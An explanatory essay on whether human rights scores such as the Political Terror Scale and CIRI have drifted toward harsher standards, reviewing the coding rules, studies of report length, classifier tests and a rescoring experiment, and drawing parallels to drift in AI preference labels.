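# Drifting Standards in Human Rights Coding and What They Imply for AI Preference Labels

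## How are human rights reports turned into scores, and how does that resemble labeling AI outputs?

Physical integrity rights protect people from torture, political imprisonment, extrajudicial killing and disappearance at the hands of the state. Governments seldom publish honest figures on these abuses, so since the early 1980s political scientists have relied on annual country reports, at first from Amnesty International and the US State Department and later from Human Rights Watch as well. Coders read each report and use written rules to give it a score. The scores now cover more than four decades and nearly every country, and researchers use them to study whether repression has risen or fallen. For over a decade, they have argued about whether the standard behind the scores has become stricter, so that the same conduct would get a worse score today than it did in 1985.

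Companies that build AI systems rely on similar judgments. People, and increasingly other AI models, read a model's outputs and record which is better, or how well an output meets a written norm. If the standard behind those labels changes, comparing this year's labels with last year's could mislead for the same reason. How far the parallel holds depends on how the human rights scores and the AI labels are produced.

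### Why scholars began to score the reports

The legal basis for the State Department's human rights reports is two sections that Congress added to the Foreign Assistance Act in the mid-1970s, when it wanted human rights to count in foreign policy (Congressional Research Service, 2025). According to CSIS's *What Are the U.S. Department of State Human Rights Reports?*, starting in 1977 the secretary of state had to report every year on countries that received assistance, and in 1979 Congress extended the requirement to all members of the United Nations. The reports are written in prose and do not rank countries or compare the severity of abuses, so anyone who wanted to know whether aid money followed the law had to do the ranking themselves.

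In Binghamton University's *Data project ranks how well countries around the globe protect human rights*, political scientist David Cingranelli recalls starting in 1982 with Latin American countries, to see whether US aid was related to the recipients' human rights conduct. A group at Purdue University studied the same question in *Human Rights and U.S. Foreign Assistance from Nixon to Carter* (Stohl, Carleton and Johnson, 1984), which compared aid flows with records of abuse. The paper found that more aid went to the worse violators under Nixon and Ford, but found no clear pattern under Carter.

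These early studies mostly needed scores that distinguished bad governments from worse ones. Measuring a forty-year trend also requires a 3 in 1985 to mean the same thing as a 3 in 2024.

### The Political Terror Scale

The Purdue group's data became the Political Terror Scale (PTS). Its first version covered 59 countries from 1976 to 1983, according to Wood and Gibney (2010), in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS)*; Gibney has managed the project since 1984. The group took its five levels from a 1980 yearbook by Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom. In plain words:

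- **Level 1.** The rule of law is secure. The state does not imprison people for their views, torture is rare, and political murder is extremely rare.
- **Level 2.** The state imprisons a few people for nonviolent politics. Torture and beatings are exceptional and political murder is rare.
- **Level 3.** Political imprisonment is extensive, or recently was. Political murder and brutality may be common, and the state may hold people indefinitely for their views.
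- **Level 4.** Abuse reaches large numbers. Murder, disappearance and torture are a common part of life, but they mainly strike people who involve themselves in politics or ideas.
- **Level 5.** Terror extends to the whole population, and the leaders accept no limits on their methods.

A coder first decides which allegations count. *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025) sets four tests: the abuse must have happened in the year under review, a state agent must have committed or sanctioned it, it must have taken place inside the country's borders, and it must violate physical integrity. Besides the four core abuses, the violations include rape, excessive force and forced labor, but not executions that follow a trial of international standard. The coder then weighs the remaining allegations by scope (how severe the types of abuse are), intensity (how often they occur) and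 range (how much of the population they threaten).

Monitors seldom give counts, so intensity depends heavily on adjectives. The codebook ranks these terms from "rare" and "isolated" through "reports of" and "common" up to "widespread" and "systematic". The project's texts differ slightly on this ranking. The Political Terror Scale's *Documentation* treats "systematic" torture as worse than "widespread" torture, while the codebook ranks the two words equally.

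Coders must ignore whatever else they know about a country and score the report as if it were accurate and complete. Wood and Gibney state that any bias in the reports should therefore show up in the scores. The project does not try to filter it out. When coders hesitate between two levels, they choose the lower.

The research group assigns each report at random to three coders, who work separately. If they disagree, the report goes through a second round of coding, and a third if necessary, until they settle on a score. The codebook requires only two coders, with a third to break ties. Haschke says the separate scores match in about 80 percent of cases. The coding rules have stayed the same since the early 1980s.

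Each monitor's report gets its own score, so one country can have three for the same year. The September 2025 release of the Political Terror Scale (2025) has scores from Amnesty and State Department reports for 1976 to 2024, and from Human Rights Watch reports only since 2013. For 2024, the Political Terror Scale team placed 33 percent of the State Department's 198 reports at Level 1, compared with 21 percent of Amnesty's 153 and 7 percent of Human Rights Watch's 104. Some of that gap must arise because Human Rights Watch covers far fewer countries, presumably the more troubled ones. When two monitors cover the same country, their reports usually get similar scores. According to the Political Terror Scale's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Amnesty and State Department scores for the 2006 reports matched in two-thirds of cases, and when the two differ, it is almost always by one level.

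### The CIRI index

Cingranelli and David Richards built the other widely used scheme, the Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) Human Rights Data Project. It gives separate scores for torture, extrajudicial killing, political imprisonment and disappearance. In the definitions reproduced by the Quality of Government Institute (QoG), a Swedish center that compiles political data, each right gets a 0 if violations are frequent, a 1 if they are occasional and a 2 if none occurred or none came to light. The four scores add up to an index from 0 to 8. Higher numbers mean more respect for rights, the reverse of the PTS. CIRI combines the State Department and Amnesty reports, with the State Department as the primary source, while the PTS scores them separately.

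On paper, "frequent" torture meant fifty or more confirmed cases, which scored a 0, while one to 49 cases scored a 1. If a report gave no count, words such as "widespread", "systematic" or "routine" also led to a 0. Wood and Gibney, who run the rival scale, object that reports hardly ever count torture victims, and that a state that tortures fifty people gets the same score as one that tortures fifty thousand. They also object to adding up the four rights, because this gives a disappearance the same weight as a spell in prison. Cingranelli and Richards answered critics of the index in their essay *The Cingranelli and Richards (CIRI) Human Rights Data Project*.

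A country's score can depend heavily on the scheme used. Angola in 1986 and the United Kingdom in 1991 both scored 4 on CIRI, the exact midpoint, but on the PTS Angola scored 5 and the United Kingdom 1. Wood and Gibney chose these cases to illustrate their point, but across all countries and years the two measures rank cases similarly. Their rank correlation is about 0.73 when the PTS score comes from the State Department report (1 would mean identical ordering).

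CIRI stopped in 2013. Its successor, CIRIGHTS, covers 195 countries from 1981 to 2022 in the version that QoG distributes. At least two trained students score each right, and a principal investigator decides the cases they cannot settle. Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli (2024) explain in *CIRIGHTS* that they update the scoring guidelines as human rights law and the contents of the reports change, and that they go back and correct old scores. This practice differs from that of the PTS, which matters for any study of drift.

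### One report under both schemes

Suppose a monitor publishes this invented report on a small country:

> Police routinely beat detainees to obtain confessions. In March officers shot dead two unarmed protesters. Courts jailed four journalists for criticizing the president. There were no reports of disappearances. Insurgents killed eleven villagers. In June a court convicted a policeman of a 2015 murder. Prisons were overcrowded and short of food.

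A PTS coder ignores the last three sentences because insurgents are not part of the state, the murder happened in another year, and poor prison conditions count only if officials deliberately withhold food or care. Two killings and four political prisoners fit Level 2. The beatings fit less well, because Level 2 requires them to be exceptional and Level 3 allows for common brutality. A coder who is unsure between the two levels must choose 2, but one who thinks the word "routinely" settles the question would choose 3.

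Under CIRI's definitions, the same three sentences don't count toward the score. Torture, which includes beatings, gets a 0 because of the word "routinely". Killing and political imprisonment each get a 1 and disappearance gets a 2, for a total of 4 out of 8.

If only the first sentence were changed, to "There were reports that police beat detainees," the torture score would rise to 1 and the total to 5, and the PTS coder would settle on 2 more easily. If the monitor had left the sentence out, perhaps because it thought beatings too ordinary to mention, torture would get a 2 and the total would reach 6, since CIRI does not distinguish between abuse that nobody reported and abuse that did not happen. The police behaved the same way in all three versions, and the coder applied the rules correctly each time.

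### What a preference label is

A preference label is a judgment that one AI output is better than another, or a rating of one output against a standard. In a pairwise comparison, the labeler sees a request and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers favor this format because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score either. In an absolute rating, the labeler sees one output and a written guideline, and might grade the answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 or mark whether it contains dangerous instructions. The labeler may be a contractor, a specialist such as a physician, an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up, or an AI model given the guideline in its prompt. AI labelers cost far less per judgment, so developers can collect more labels than any human workforce could supply.

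Labels serve two purposes. In evaluation, developers use them to compare versions of a model, for instance by the share of comparisons that the new version wins. In training, labels change the model itself. A common method begins by fitting a reward model, a second model that assigns each output a number *r*, to the labelers' choices. The usual assumption is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

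Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time, and an output whose reward is 2 points higher wins about 88 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce outputs with higher rewards. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the main model directly from the comparisons.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. If a labeler becomes equally harsher toward all answers, absolute ratings fall but every comparison stays the same. Comparisons do change when a labeler starts to weigh qualities differently, such as by giving more weight to caution and less to completeness. Absolute ratings are therefore more similar to PTS scores than comparisons are.

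### The two chains side by side

| | Human rights scores | AI preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A state's treatment of people in one year | A model's answer, or its actions on a task |
| Material for judgment | A monitor's country report | The output, or a log or summary of it |
| Rules | Coding rules | Labeling guidelines, or a labeler model's prompt |
| Result | PTS level 1 to 5, CIRI index 0 to 8 | A choice between outputs, or a rating |
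| Main use | Research on repression | Training and evaluation |

In both processes, the final number depends on more than the conduct being judged. Monitors can change what they put in a report, and coders can change how they read it. Similarly, a developer can change what labelers see or what the guidelines ask, and labelers can change how they apply the same guidelines. The University of Rhode Island's *2024 Global RIghts Project FAQs*, from the project behind CIRIGHTS, advise readers to treat the grades as the international community's evaluation of a country, since the reports miss many violations.

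AI labelers often judge conduct directly, without a monitor's report in between, as when they rate a chatbot's answer. But when a model has worked for hours as an agent, running programs and editing files, the labeler may see only part of the log or a summary that the model wrote. Relying on that summary is a little like scoring a government on a country report from its own interior ministry. Labelers also tend to have more freedom than PTS coders, who may use only the report. Developers often want labelers to check facts and draw on what they know.

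Human rights scores and AI training labels differ most seriously in how they affect the thing being scored. A human rights coder scores a report on a year that is already over. The scores can have consequences, and Mark and colleagues note that donor countries and the World Bank consult them, but states don't rebuild their police forces to match their PTS levels. Training labels do change a model's behavior, because they help to set what it is trained to do. Suppose labelers grow stricter in spring about overconfident medical answers, and a model trained on their labels comes out in summer and hedges more. Its summer ratings then reflect both the stricter standard and the change in behavior that the standard caused. These effects are harder to separate than they would be for a state whose police never saw the scores. Labels that developers collect purely for evaluation are more like human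 rights scores, at least until someone uses the results to decide what to train next.

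## Why did scholars suspect that the standard had become stricter?

Between the late 1970s and 2010, elected governments replaced many dictatorships, human rights norms spread, and far more organizations began to watch for abuse. Yet the yearly averages of two human rights scores, the PTS and the CIRI index, stayed essentially flat for about 35 years, as *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) shows. Hundreds of studies rely on these scores, including studies of whether treaties restrain governments. If the scores are right, decades of campaigning and lawmaking did little to reduce how much states torture and kill.

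The way coverage grew makes the flat trend even more surprising. Clark and Sikkink (2010) point out in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* that Amnesty's early reports tended to leave out countries with milder problems. When those countries entered the data, the average should have improved somewhat even if no government had changed its conduct.

### The information paradox

In a 1998 book on activist networks, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink briefly described an "information paradox". As activists publicize new kinds of abuse and learn more about old ones, a country can seem to be getting worse when outsiders just know more about it. Medicine has the same problem when wider screening raises the number of known cases of a disease.

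Sikkink and Ann Marie Clark later looked for the paradox in the PTS and CIRI, and they had good reason to expect it because the monitors had grown. In the early 1970s one person at the State Department was responsible for human rights, and by the end of the Clinton administration the human rights bureau had more than 100 staff. Amnesty's staff grew from 40 in 1976 to 150 in 1981. Both monitors also draw on local human rights groups, whose number in Latin America rose from 220 to 550 between 1981 and 1990.

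Brazil is Clark and Sikkink's most striking case. A military government ruled the country until 1985, yet its score on the PTS, where higher is worse, averaged 3 in the 1970s and 1980s and about 4 in the two democratic decades that followed. Its score on the CIRI index, where lower is worse, fell from 4.4 in the 1980s to 3.3. An official Brazilian commission later listed the known political killings and disappearances and found none after 1985. Clark and Sikkink think the scores got worse because monitors had turned their attention to police violence against criminal suspects and the poor. They consider it quite possible that the police were just as brutal under the military government, when hardly anyone was documenting it.

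The case is suggestive but has gaps. The commission dated the worst political killing to 1971–1974, before the PTS begins, so the scores don't cover the regime's most violent years. Clark and Sikkink also have no count of police killings in the 1970s to compare with later ones. In its 1987 report on Brazil, the State Department wrote of police beatings and anonymous killings of criminals: "These phenomena are not new, but their frequency apparently is increasing." If that was correct, a real increase in abuse explains part of the worse score.

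Guatemala adds a complication because some early reports were lenient for political reasons. In 1982, at the height of the army's campaign against the Maya, the State Department wrote that the armed forces' conduct had improved by late in the year. A CIA cable from that February had described orders to destroy villages that cooperated with the guerrillas. PTS coders gave the State Department's reports a 4 in the worst years, 1980 to 1983, and mostly a 4 until 1997. Amnesty's reports got a 5, the worst level, every year from 1977 to 1985, so the Amnesty scores could not reflect either the descent into genocide or the partial recovery from it. Scores on a scale with a ceiling can stay flat while conditions change a great deal, even if nobody's standard changes.

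In the published version of the article, Clark and Sikkink (2013) reported information effects in both the monitors' reports and the coded scores, and advised extra caution when using the scores to judge change.

### Better knowledge and a stricter norm

Fariss turned the suspicion into a general theory. His "standard of accountability" is the set of expectations monitors use to hold states responsible for repression. He argues that it has become stricter for three reasons. Monitors look harder for abuse, gathering more and better information on each country. They also look in more places, as a growing network of partner organizations helps them reach more prisons, witnesses and victims. Finally, they classify more acts as abuse, because they keep pressing governments for reform after the worst abuses end and so expect more of governments as the world's average conduct improves.

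Looking harder and in more places gives monitors more information, while classifying more acts as abuse changes the norm they apply. Guatemala shows how monitors' information can improve while the norm stays fixed. Repression in the early 1980s forced two of the country's most prominent human rights groups to close. Local groups began to work again in the mid-1980s, and in 1990 the Catholic archbishop opened a human rights office that became the most professional of them. Monitors were therefore more likely to learn of a political murder in 1992 than of one in 1982, although Amnesty would have condemned either.

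As an example of a change in the norm itself, Fariss cites *Selmouni v. France*, a 1999 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about a man whom French police had beaten in custody. The court said that acts it had once classified as "inhuman and degrading treatment" rather than torture could be classified differently in future. Its reason was that protecting human rights required an "increasingly high standard", so the same act could receive a different label without any new facts about it.

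*Selmouni* is strong evidence about European law because institutions rarely announce that their own standards have risen. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because the judges don't write country reports and Fariss does not show that the State Department or Amnesty adopted their reasoning. PTS and CIRI coders also already count beatings, so moving an act from one legal category to the other need not change a country's score.

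Amnesty's own history bears more directly on the data. In the 1960s and 1970s it concentrated on political prisoners, so it did not report killings outside prisons, and it did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976. By 1987 it was criticizing Brazil for failing to investigate murders by gunmen hired by landowners. Amnesty had learned more about those murders by sending missions to Brazil, but it had also come to hold the state responsible for violence committed by others.

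Clark and Sikkink use "information effects" to mean both wider mandates and better knowledge, and Fariss's standard of accountability also covers both. But wider mandates and better knowledge have different implications for old scores. If monitors only know more now, the early reports missed abuse that their writers would have condemned. If the norm changed, the early writers may have known about an act and not thought it worth reporting, and it is harder to say whether the resulting score was an error.

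### What longer reports prove

The evidence that scholars cite most often is that the reports have become longer. Fariss gives these figures for the State Department's reports on Guatemala:

| Year | Words on torture | Words in whole report | CIRI torture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 329 | 3,930 | 0 (frequent) |
| 1991 | 562 | 5,768 | 1 (occasional) |
| 2001 | 3,669 | 32,064 | 0 (frequent) |

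Guatemala got a worse score for 2001 than for 1991, even though its civil war was still going on in 1991 and had ended by 2001. Fariss suggests that the reason could be the extra detail, wider coverage by local groups, a stricter norm, or continued pressure for reform. Three reports aren't enough to distinguish between these, or to rule out that torture really was more frequent in 2001. The shortest torture section, from 1981, also got the worst possible score, so a monitor can evidently convey frequent torture in 329 words. The whole report grew about eightfold and the torture section elevenfold, so much of the extra text on torture came with the report's general expansion.

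Clark and Sikkink tested the effect of report length across Latin America. State Department reports there grew by about 344 words a year between 1981 and 2006, while Amnesty's showed no trend in length. They then predicted each country's PTS score from its score the year before, the length of the report, and the score coders gave the other monitor's report. The other monitor's score stood in for actual conditions.

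Longer reports did get worse scores, but the effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, an extra 1,000 words in a State Department report worsened the PTS score by about 0.0035. Twenty-five years of growth at 344 words a year would worsen the score by roughly an eighth of one PTS level, or about a fifth counting the effect of each year's score on the next. Length had a detectable effect on the CIRI index for Amnesty's reports but not for the State Department's.

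These estimates could be off in either direction. If both monitors became stricter together, the other monitor's score would absorb much of the shared drift, and the test would understate it. But a report may be longer because one monitor covered a real abuse that the other missed, which would make length look more important than it is. A coder in 2001 had much more to read than a coder in 1981, but length alone doesn't show what the extra words were about. A monitor could also write more because it repeated itself or wanted to look committed to human rights.

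### What the extra words are about

Bagozzi and Berliner (2016), in *The Politics of Scrutiny in Human Rights Monitoring*, later analyzed the text of 6,298 State Department reports from 1977 to 2012. They used a topic model, which is software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each report belongs to each group. The topics included killings and disappearances, freedom of expression and labor rights, and the space given to each varied markedly over time and between countries. Reports on US allies tended to give more attention to violations of physical integrity rights, while American domestic politics had no systematic effect on the choice of topics.

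Park, Greene and Colaresi (2020), in *Human Rights are (Increasingly) Plural*, asked whether the reports had come to cover more rights, and in finer detail. They began with the headings in the State Department's reports. In 1977 there were 11, counting subheadings, and "Denial of Fair Public Trial" had no subdivisions. By 2015 that section had several, including one on trial procedures and one on political prisoners.

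But the reports sometimes covered a topic before giving it its own heading. Corruption got its own section only in 2005, though earlier reports had discussed it under arrests and trials. Park and colleagues therefore trained algorithms on paragraphs from the 2015 and 2016 reports, using 112 of the most specific headings as labels. They then used the algorithms to sort the paragraphs of every earlier year, and counted a right as covered if it averaged at least one paragraph per country report. By that rule, the State Department covered 2 specific rights in 1977 and 62 in 2014. Coverage of prison conditions grew from 0.14 paragraphs per report to about five, and coverage of rape and domestic violence grew from almost nothing to about five. Coverage of arbitrary arrest stayed roughly constant.

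Part of the jump from 2 to 62 must come from longer reports, because the total number of paragraphs rose from 1,861 to 31,773 and a longer report passes the one-paragraph threshold more easily. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues found that Amnesty's reports also came to cover more rights, using a lower threshold to suit their shorter length, and Clark and Sikkink had found that Amnesty's Latin American entries did not grow longer up to 2006.

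Park and colleagues also measured how confidently the algorithms could match a paragraph to a single right. On a scale that runs to about 6.8 bits, confidence rose from 5.41 in 1977 to 6.43 in 2014. They take this as a sign that newer reports draw sharper distinctions. It could also reflect the training data, since an algorithm trained on prose from 2015 will probably have more difficulty classifying prose from 1977.

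This is good evidence that the reports changed, but it doesn't show that a stricter standard lowered the scores. Many of the new topics, such as corruption and discrimination at work, lie outside physical integrity rights, so coders should ignore them, along with most accounts of poor prison conditions. Park and colleagues say that their argument concerns which rights the monitors judge, and that it leaves open whether the threshold for violating any one right has moved. They also measured the tone of the State Department's reports from 1977 to 2016 and found no clear trend toward harsher language. They attribute the steady tone to monitors turning to new problems as governments fixed old ones, but the tone would also stay steady if governments had fixed very little.

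### The case that the scores are right

David Richards, one of CIRI's creators, replied to Clark and Sikkink in 2016 that information effects were a myth. Greene, Park and Colaresi explain in *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs* that the core of the objection is that coders respond to particular words, whatever the report's length. If a monitor calls torture "widespread", the country gets a 0 for torture whether the section has 300 words or 3,000. Richards could therefore accept that the reports had grown and still deny that the scores had drifted. He also found the overall scales stable, with few exceptions.

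The objection works well against any argument that infers biased scores directly from word counts, and it fits the finding that the length of State Department reports had no detectable effect on the CIRI index. It is less convincing when a report lacks a decisive adjective. *Human Rights Texts*, by Fariss, Linder and colleagues, reproduces the CIRI guidelines, under which words such as "many" or "numerous" leave the choice between 0 and 1 to the coder, who should look for signs of a pattern of abuse. Thirty described incidents look more like a pattern than three do, and a monitor with more staff and better local contacts can describe more incidents. It may also be readier to write "widespread" once it knows of more cases. A coder who followed the rules perfectly would pass that change on to the score.

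Clark and Sikkink (2016) responded to Richards's arguments about word counts, their use of Latin American cases and the global CIRI averages. It is fair to question the choice of cases, because information effects may be larger in Latin America than elsewhere. The region had some of the world's best-documented state killings and rapid growth in local human rights groups.

Peter Haschke and Mark Gibney, who work on the PTS, have raised the possibility that the scores are flat because conditions really are static. Elections don't necessarily change how police treat suspects, and some older evidence also supports this possibility. In *Respect for Human Rights after the End of the Cold War*, Richards and Cingranelli (1999) studied 79 countries and found that torture, disappearances and extrajudicial killings continued at about the same rate after the Cold War, while respect for the right against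 political imprisonment improved significantly. Any drift was therefore too weak to hide every improvement. But their measures of torture and killing could have drifted too, so the study can't show that those abuses really stayed constant.

The scores would stay flat if conduct had not changed, or if conduct had improved while monitors became stricter at about the same pace. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using the annual reports alone, so Fariss built a statistical model that also uses records of mass killings and other extreme events. Researchers revise those records as new evidence emerges.

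## Do the coders drift, or the reports they read?

Researchers can still reread what the State Department wrote about how the Brazilian police behaved in 1985, even though they can't observe that behavior now. If coders today would give the same text a different score, the coding has drifted, regardless of what the police did. This test can show researchers something about where drift enters the data without their knowing whether repression rose or fell.

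### Two stages

In *What bias?*, Haschke and Arnon (2020) separated several kinds of bias that earlier critics had conflated, and asked whether each varies over time or between places. A constant bias cannot flatten a trend. If the State Department had always been equally lenient toward the same American allies, comparisons between those allies and other countries would be wrong, but the leniency would not distort any country's own trend.

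*The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (Arnon, Haschke and Park 2023) and its *Appendix* sort drift by the stage at which it enters. Events-to-reports bias enters when monitors turn a year's events into a report, and it covers stricter norms, better information and political pressure on the writers. Reports-to-scores bias enters when coders turn the report into a number, either because the project changes its written rules or because coders come to read the same rules differently. The PTS's written rules are fixed, so on that scale reports-to-scores bias can only come from a change in how coders read them. That change could happen unnoticed as new coders replace old ones or as current ideas about human rights affect how a coder reads an account of a beating.

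The remedy depends on whether the coders or the monitors drifted. A project could correct drift among its coders by having its present team rescore the whole archive. Rescoring would achieve little if the monitors drifted, because an abuse that the State Department left out of its 1982 report would still be missing.

Arnon, Haschke and Park help run the PTS, so they have some interest in finding that its coders did not cause the drift. But their role also let them run an experiment on those coders that no outsider could have run, and they published the counts that let others check their conclusion.

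### Why agreement among coders cannot settle it

The 80 percent match between PTS coders shows that the coders of any one year share a standard. It doesn't rule out drift, because they may not share that standard with the coders of 1985. The same limit applies to the even better figure from Arnon and colleagues, who found that fewer than 5 percent of reports needed another round of coding.

A little algebra makes the reason plain. Write a coder's score as

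score = r + d_t + e_i

where *r* is the score the report would have received under the original reading of the rules, *d_t* is a shift shared by everyone who codes in year *t*, and *e_i* is the individual coder's own deviation. When two coders score the same report in the same year, their scores differ by e_1 − e_2. The shared shift cancels, however large it is. If three coders had given a report a 3 in 1985, and three others gave the same report a 4 in 2015, agreement would be perfect in both years and the drift would be a full level.

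The PTS team settles most disagreements by informal discussion. This may help keep the standard steady if experienced coders pass on their reading of the rules to newcomers. But discussion can also lead coders to shift their standard together.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, draw the same distinction for people who label text for language software. They treat agreement between people and one person's stability over time as separate measurements. They expected high agreement and low stability to occur together only rarely, for instance when a movement like #MeToo shifts a whole population's values. Coders who all became stricter together would show this combination. Researchers in that field hardly ever look for it. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported how often people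 agreed with their own earlier labels.

In a small experiment, 16 crowdworkers labeled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. On average, they repeated their own label only 74 percent of the time. Earlier labelers had disagreed about these texts, so workers would probably be more consistent on ordinary material. Still, it is hard to believe that many people's values changed in two weeks. Someone who changes a score on a second reading may just be inconsistent, and random changes largely cancel out in a yearly average. To show drift, a researcher has to find that the changes lean in one direction.

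### Old scores as a training set

A trained algorithm always gives the same text the same score. Researchers can therefore train one on one decade's reports and scores and use it as a stand-in for that decade's coders.

Greene, Park and Colaresi (2019) tried this with State Department reports and PTS scores. They trained algorithms on ten-year windows between 1978 and 2005, then used them to predict the scores for 2006 to 2010. The older the window, the less accurate the predictions. When tested on other reports from their own window, the algorithms got about three-quarters of the scores right whichever window they were trained on, so the early scores were no harder to learn than the later ones.

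Arnon and colleagues repeated the exercise with text closer to what coders actually use. PTS coders score only Section 1 of each State Department report, the part on physical integrity, while Greene and colleagues had fed in whole reports. The new study also covered Amnesty's reports and the CIRI index. For each combination of reports and scores, it used 29 models, ranging from simple programs that count words and short phrases to neural networks. The earliest models learned from 1977 to 1986, the next from 1978 to 1987, and so on up to 2002 to 2011. All of them then had to predict the scores for the same later reports, from 2012 to 2016. (CIRI's scores end in 2011, so the CIRI models must have faced an earlier test period.)

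Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percent from the earliest window to the latest, and the latest models got roughly 190 to 280 more scores right. If the link between words and scores had stayed the same, accuracy should have been about the same in every window. When Arnon and colleagues looked at each CIRI right separately, accuracy rose by 25 to 40 percent for torture and political imprisonment but hardly at all for killings and disappearances. Fariss had found a different pattern.

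They also checked the direction of the errors by averaging the predicted score minus the actual score. Models trained on the early windows predicted PTS scores that were too low, meaning too lenient, and the gap shrank as the training years approached the test years. Coders evidently gave the reports of the 2010s worse scores than a model trained on the 1980s would predict.

Greene and colleagues had looked for the same lenient error but had not found it consistently, and some of their algorithms erred in the opposite direction. The irrelevant text in their version may have blurred the result, or the direction of the error may depend on which years are used for testing. The evidence that accuracy falls is therefore stronger than the evidence that the errors are lenient.

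### Could new vocabulary explain the result?

Text classifiers tend to get worse with age, whatever they classify. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) and *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) both treat this as a general problem. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) studied software that moderates online comments. Models trained on older comments scored up to 0.31 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they classified newer ones, partly because the pandemic had given people new things to write about.

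New words could also produce the lenient error. Suppose reports from the 1980s describe "beatings", while later ones also describe "stress positions". A coder knows that both count as abuse and applies the rules as before. A word-counting model trained on the 1980s reports has no score for "stress positions", so it leaves the phrase out of its calculation and predicts a milder score. The model becomes less accurate and its errors lean toward leniency, even though neither the monitor nor the coder has changed standards.

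Arnon and colleagues doubt that style explains their result, but their own evidence makes this hard to accept. They reason that official reports have an organized structure and a manner of writing that rarely changes, yet their appendix shows Section 1 of the State Department report growing from 5 subsections in 1977 to 28 in 2016. They also decided against using reports from the 1980s and 1990s in their experiment on coders, partly because the style would have revealed the period.

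The contrast between rights is better evidence against a general change in the reports' prose. The same department wrote about torture and killings in the same years, presumably in much the same style, yet only the torture models lost accuracy over time. A general change in prose should have made both sets of models less accurate. However, accuracy is a poor measure when most countries get the same score. If nearly every country scores 2 for disappearances, a model can do well in any decade by always predicting 2.

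The reverse test in the appendix, which used models trained on later windows to predict the scores for 1977 to 1981, is more informative. Accuracy again fell with distance in time, by 10 to 30 percent, and this time the PTS predictions were too harsh. Unfamiliar words alone don't explain that very well. In the study of comment moderation, models trained on later text lost little or no accuracy on earlier text, perhaps because news vocabulary accumulates. If missing words simply made a report look milder, the later models' predictions for old reports should have been too lenient. A model may default to the most common scores from its training years when a text contains few familiar words, but this seems unlikely to account for much, because average PTS scores barely moved.

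The results in both directions are consistent with the same wording receiving harsher scores over time, but they don't show whether the coders or the State Department's writing changed. According to the Political Terror Scale (PTS) team, political scientists Steven Poe and Neal Tate did much of the coding for 1976 to 1979. If they scored leniently, late models would look too harsh on the late 1970s even if the State Department had never changed how it wrote.

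Greene and colleagues also found that words for particular harms, such as "displaced", "mines" and "raped", became more useful to their algorithms for predicting bad scores in the later windows. The importance of "common", "regularly" and "routinely", which indicate how often abuse happens, stayed steady, though that of "widespread" and "numerous" did not. This partly supports Richards's view that coders respond to fixed keywords, but it also suggests that the kinds of abuse behind a bad score changed.

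Neither test can detect a change in how readily monitors use a word. If monitors start to write "widespread" more often for the same conditions, coders still give the word the same score, and a classifier trained on any decade still predicts that score correctly. Fariss's theory is largely about changes of this sort, so even a perfect result on the classifier test would not have refuted it. The classifiers can detect a change in how words map onto scores, but that change could come from the writers or the coders.

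### Rescoring the reports of 2005

To distinguish drift in the coders from drift in the reports, Arnon and colleagues had coders score old reports again. In the fall of 2016, while the PTS team was scoring the State Department's reports on 2015, they mixed in about 200 reports on 2005. They removed dates and other obvious clues to the period from both sets. Eight coders each received 50 to 60 randomly assigned reports on each year, never two on the same country. The team scored every report by its usual procedure. The coders knew they were taking part in an experiment but not what it was for. The design would be easy to apply to AI labels.

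Each 2005 report now had an original score from 2006 and a new one from 2016. After the researchers dropped small countries that the PTS had not covered in 2005, the appendix has 177 pairs:

| New score compared with the original | Reports |
|---|---|
| Two levels milder | 2 |
| One level milder | 36 |
| The same | 118 |
| One level harsher | 21 |

Two-thirds of the scores did not change. The average fell from 2.56 to 2.45, so the coders of 2016 were slightly more lenient. (One sentence in the appendix mistakenly describes this as a move toward stringency.) Arnon and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from zero (p = 0.37). They concluded that the coders were unlikely to be the source of the harsher scores, which left changes in the monitors as the remaining explanation.

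They had also trained models on the 2015 reports to predict the 2005 scores. Those models did poorly, even though people had mostly reproduced the old scores. Both results cover the same ten years, which suggests that much of what makes the models fail is in the text, and that human readers can cope with it.

### A small shift toward leniency

The same 177 reports appear in both sets of scores, but the published test compares the sets as though they came from unrelated groups of reports. Its margin of error therefore includes the large differences between peaceful and violent countries, which are irrelevant to whether the coders changed.

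Examiners in educational testing often rescore old answers to check for drift, usually with a paired test, which looks at the change in each answer's score. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that even a paired test can mislead when examiners pick the old answers by their original scores, for example by taking equal numbers of good and bad ones. Arnon and colleagues rescored nearly all the 2005 reports, so this warning hardly applies to their study.

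Their table has enough data for a simple paired test, which they did not report. Of the 177 scores, 118 stayed the same, 38 became milder and 21 became harsher. If each of the 59 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.04). A paired t-test calculated from the same counts, which also accounts for the size of each change, gives p ≈ 0.02 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.20 of a level toward leniency. Comparing each report with itself reduces the standard error from 0.12 to about 0.045.

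So the finding of no significant change depends on the choice of test. The paired result is still only modest evidence. Both calculations treat the 177 changes as independent, but they were not fully independent because eight coders shared the work and each read about a third of the old reports. One unusually lenient coder could have moved many scores at once. But when Arnon and colleagues removed each senior coder's scores in turn, their estimates stayed similar.

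The experiment itself may also have produced the shift. Coders read the 2005 reports alongside reports from 2015, and if the newer ones described abuse in more detail, the older ones may have looked mild by comparison. Removing dates could matter too, since PTS coders must leave out abuses from earlier years and may have left out some whose year they could no longer tell. The coders in 2006 read complete reports and had no 2015 reports to compare them with.

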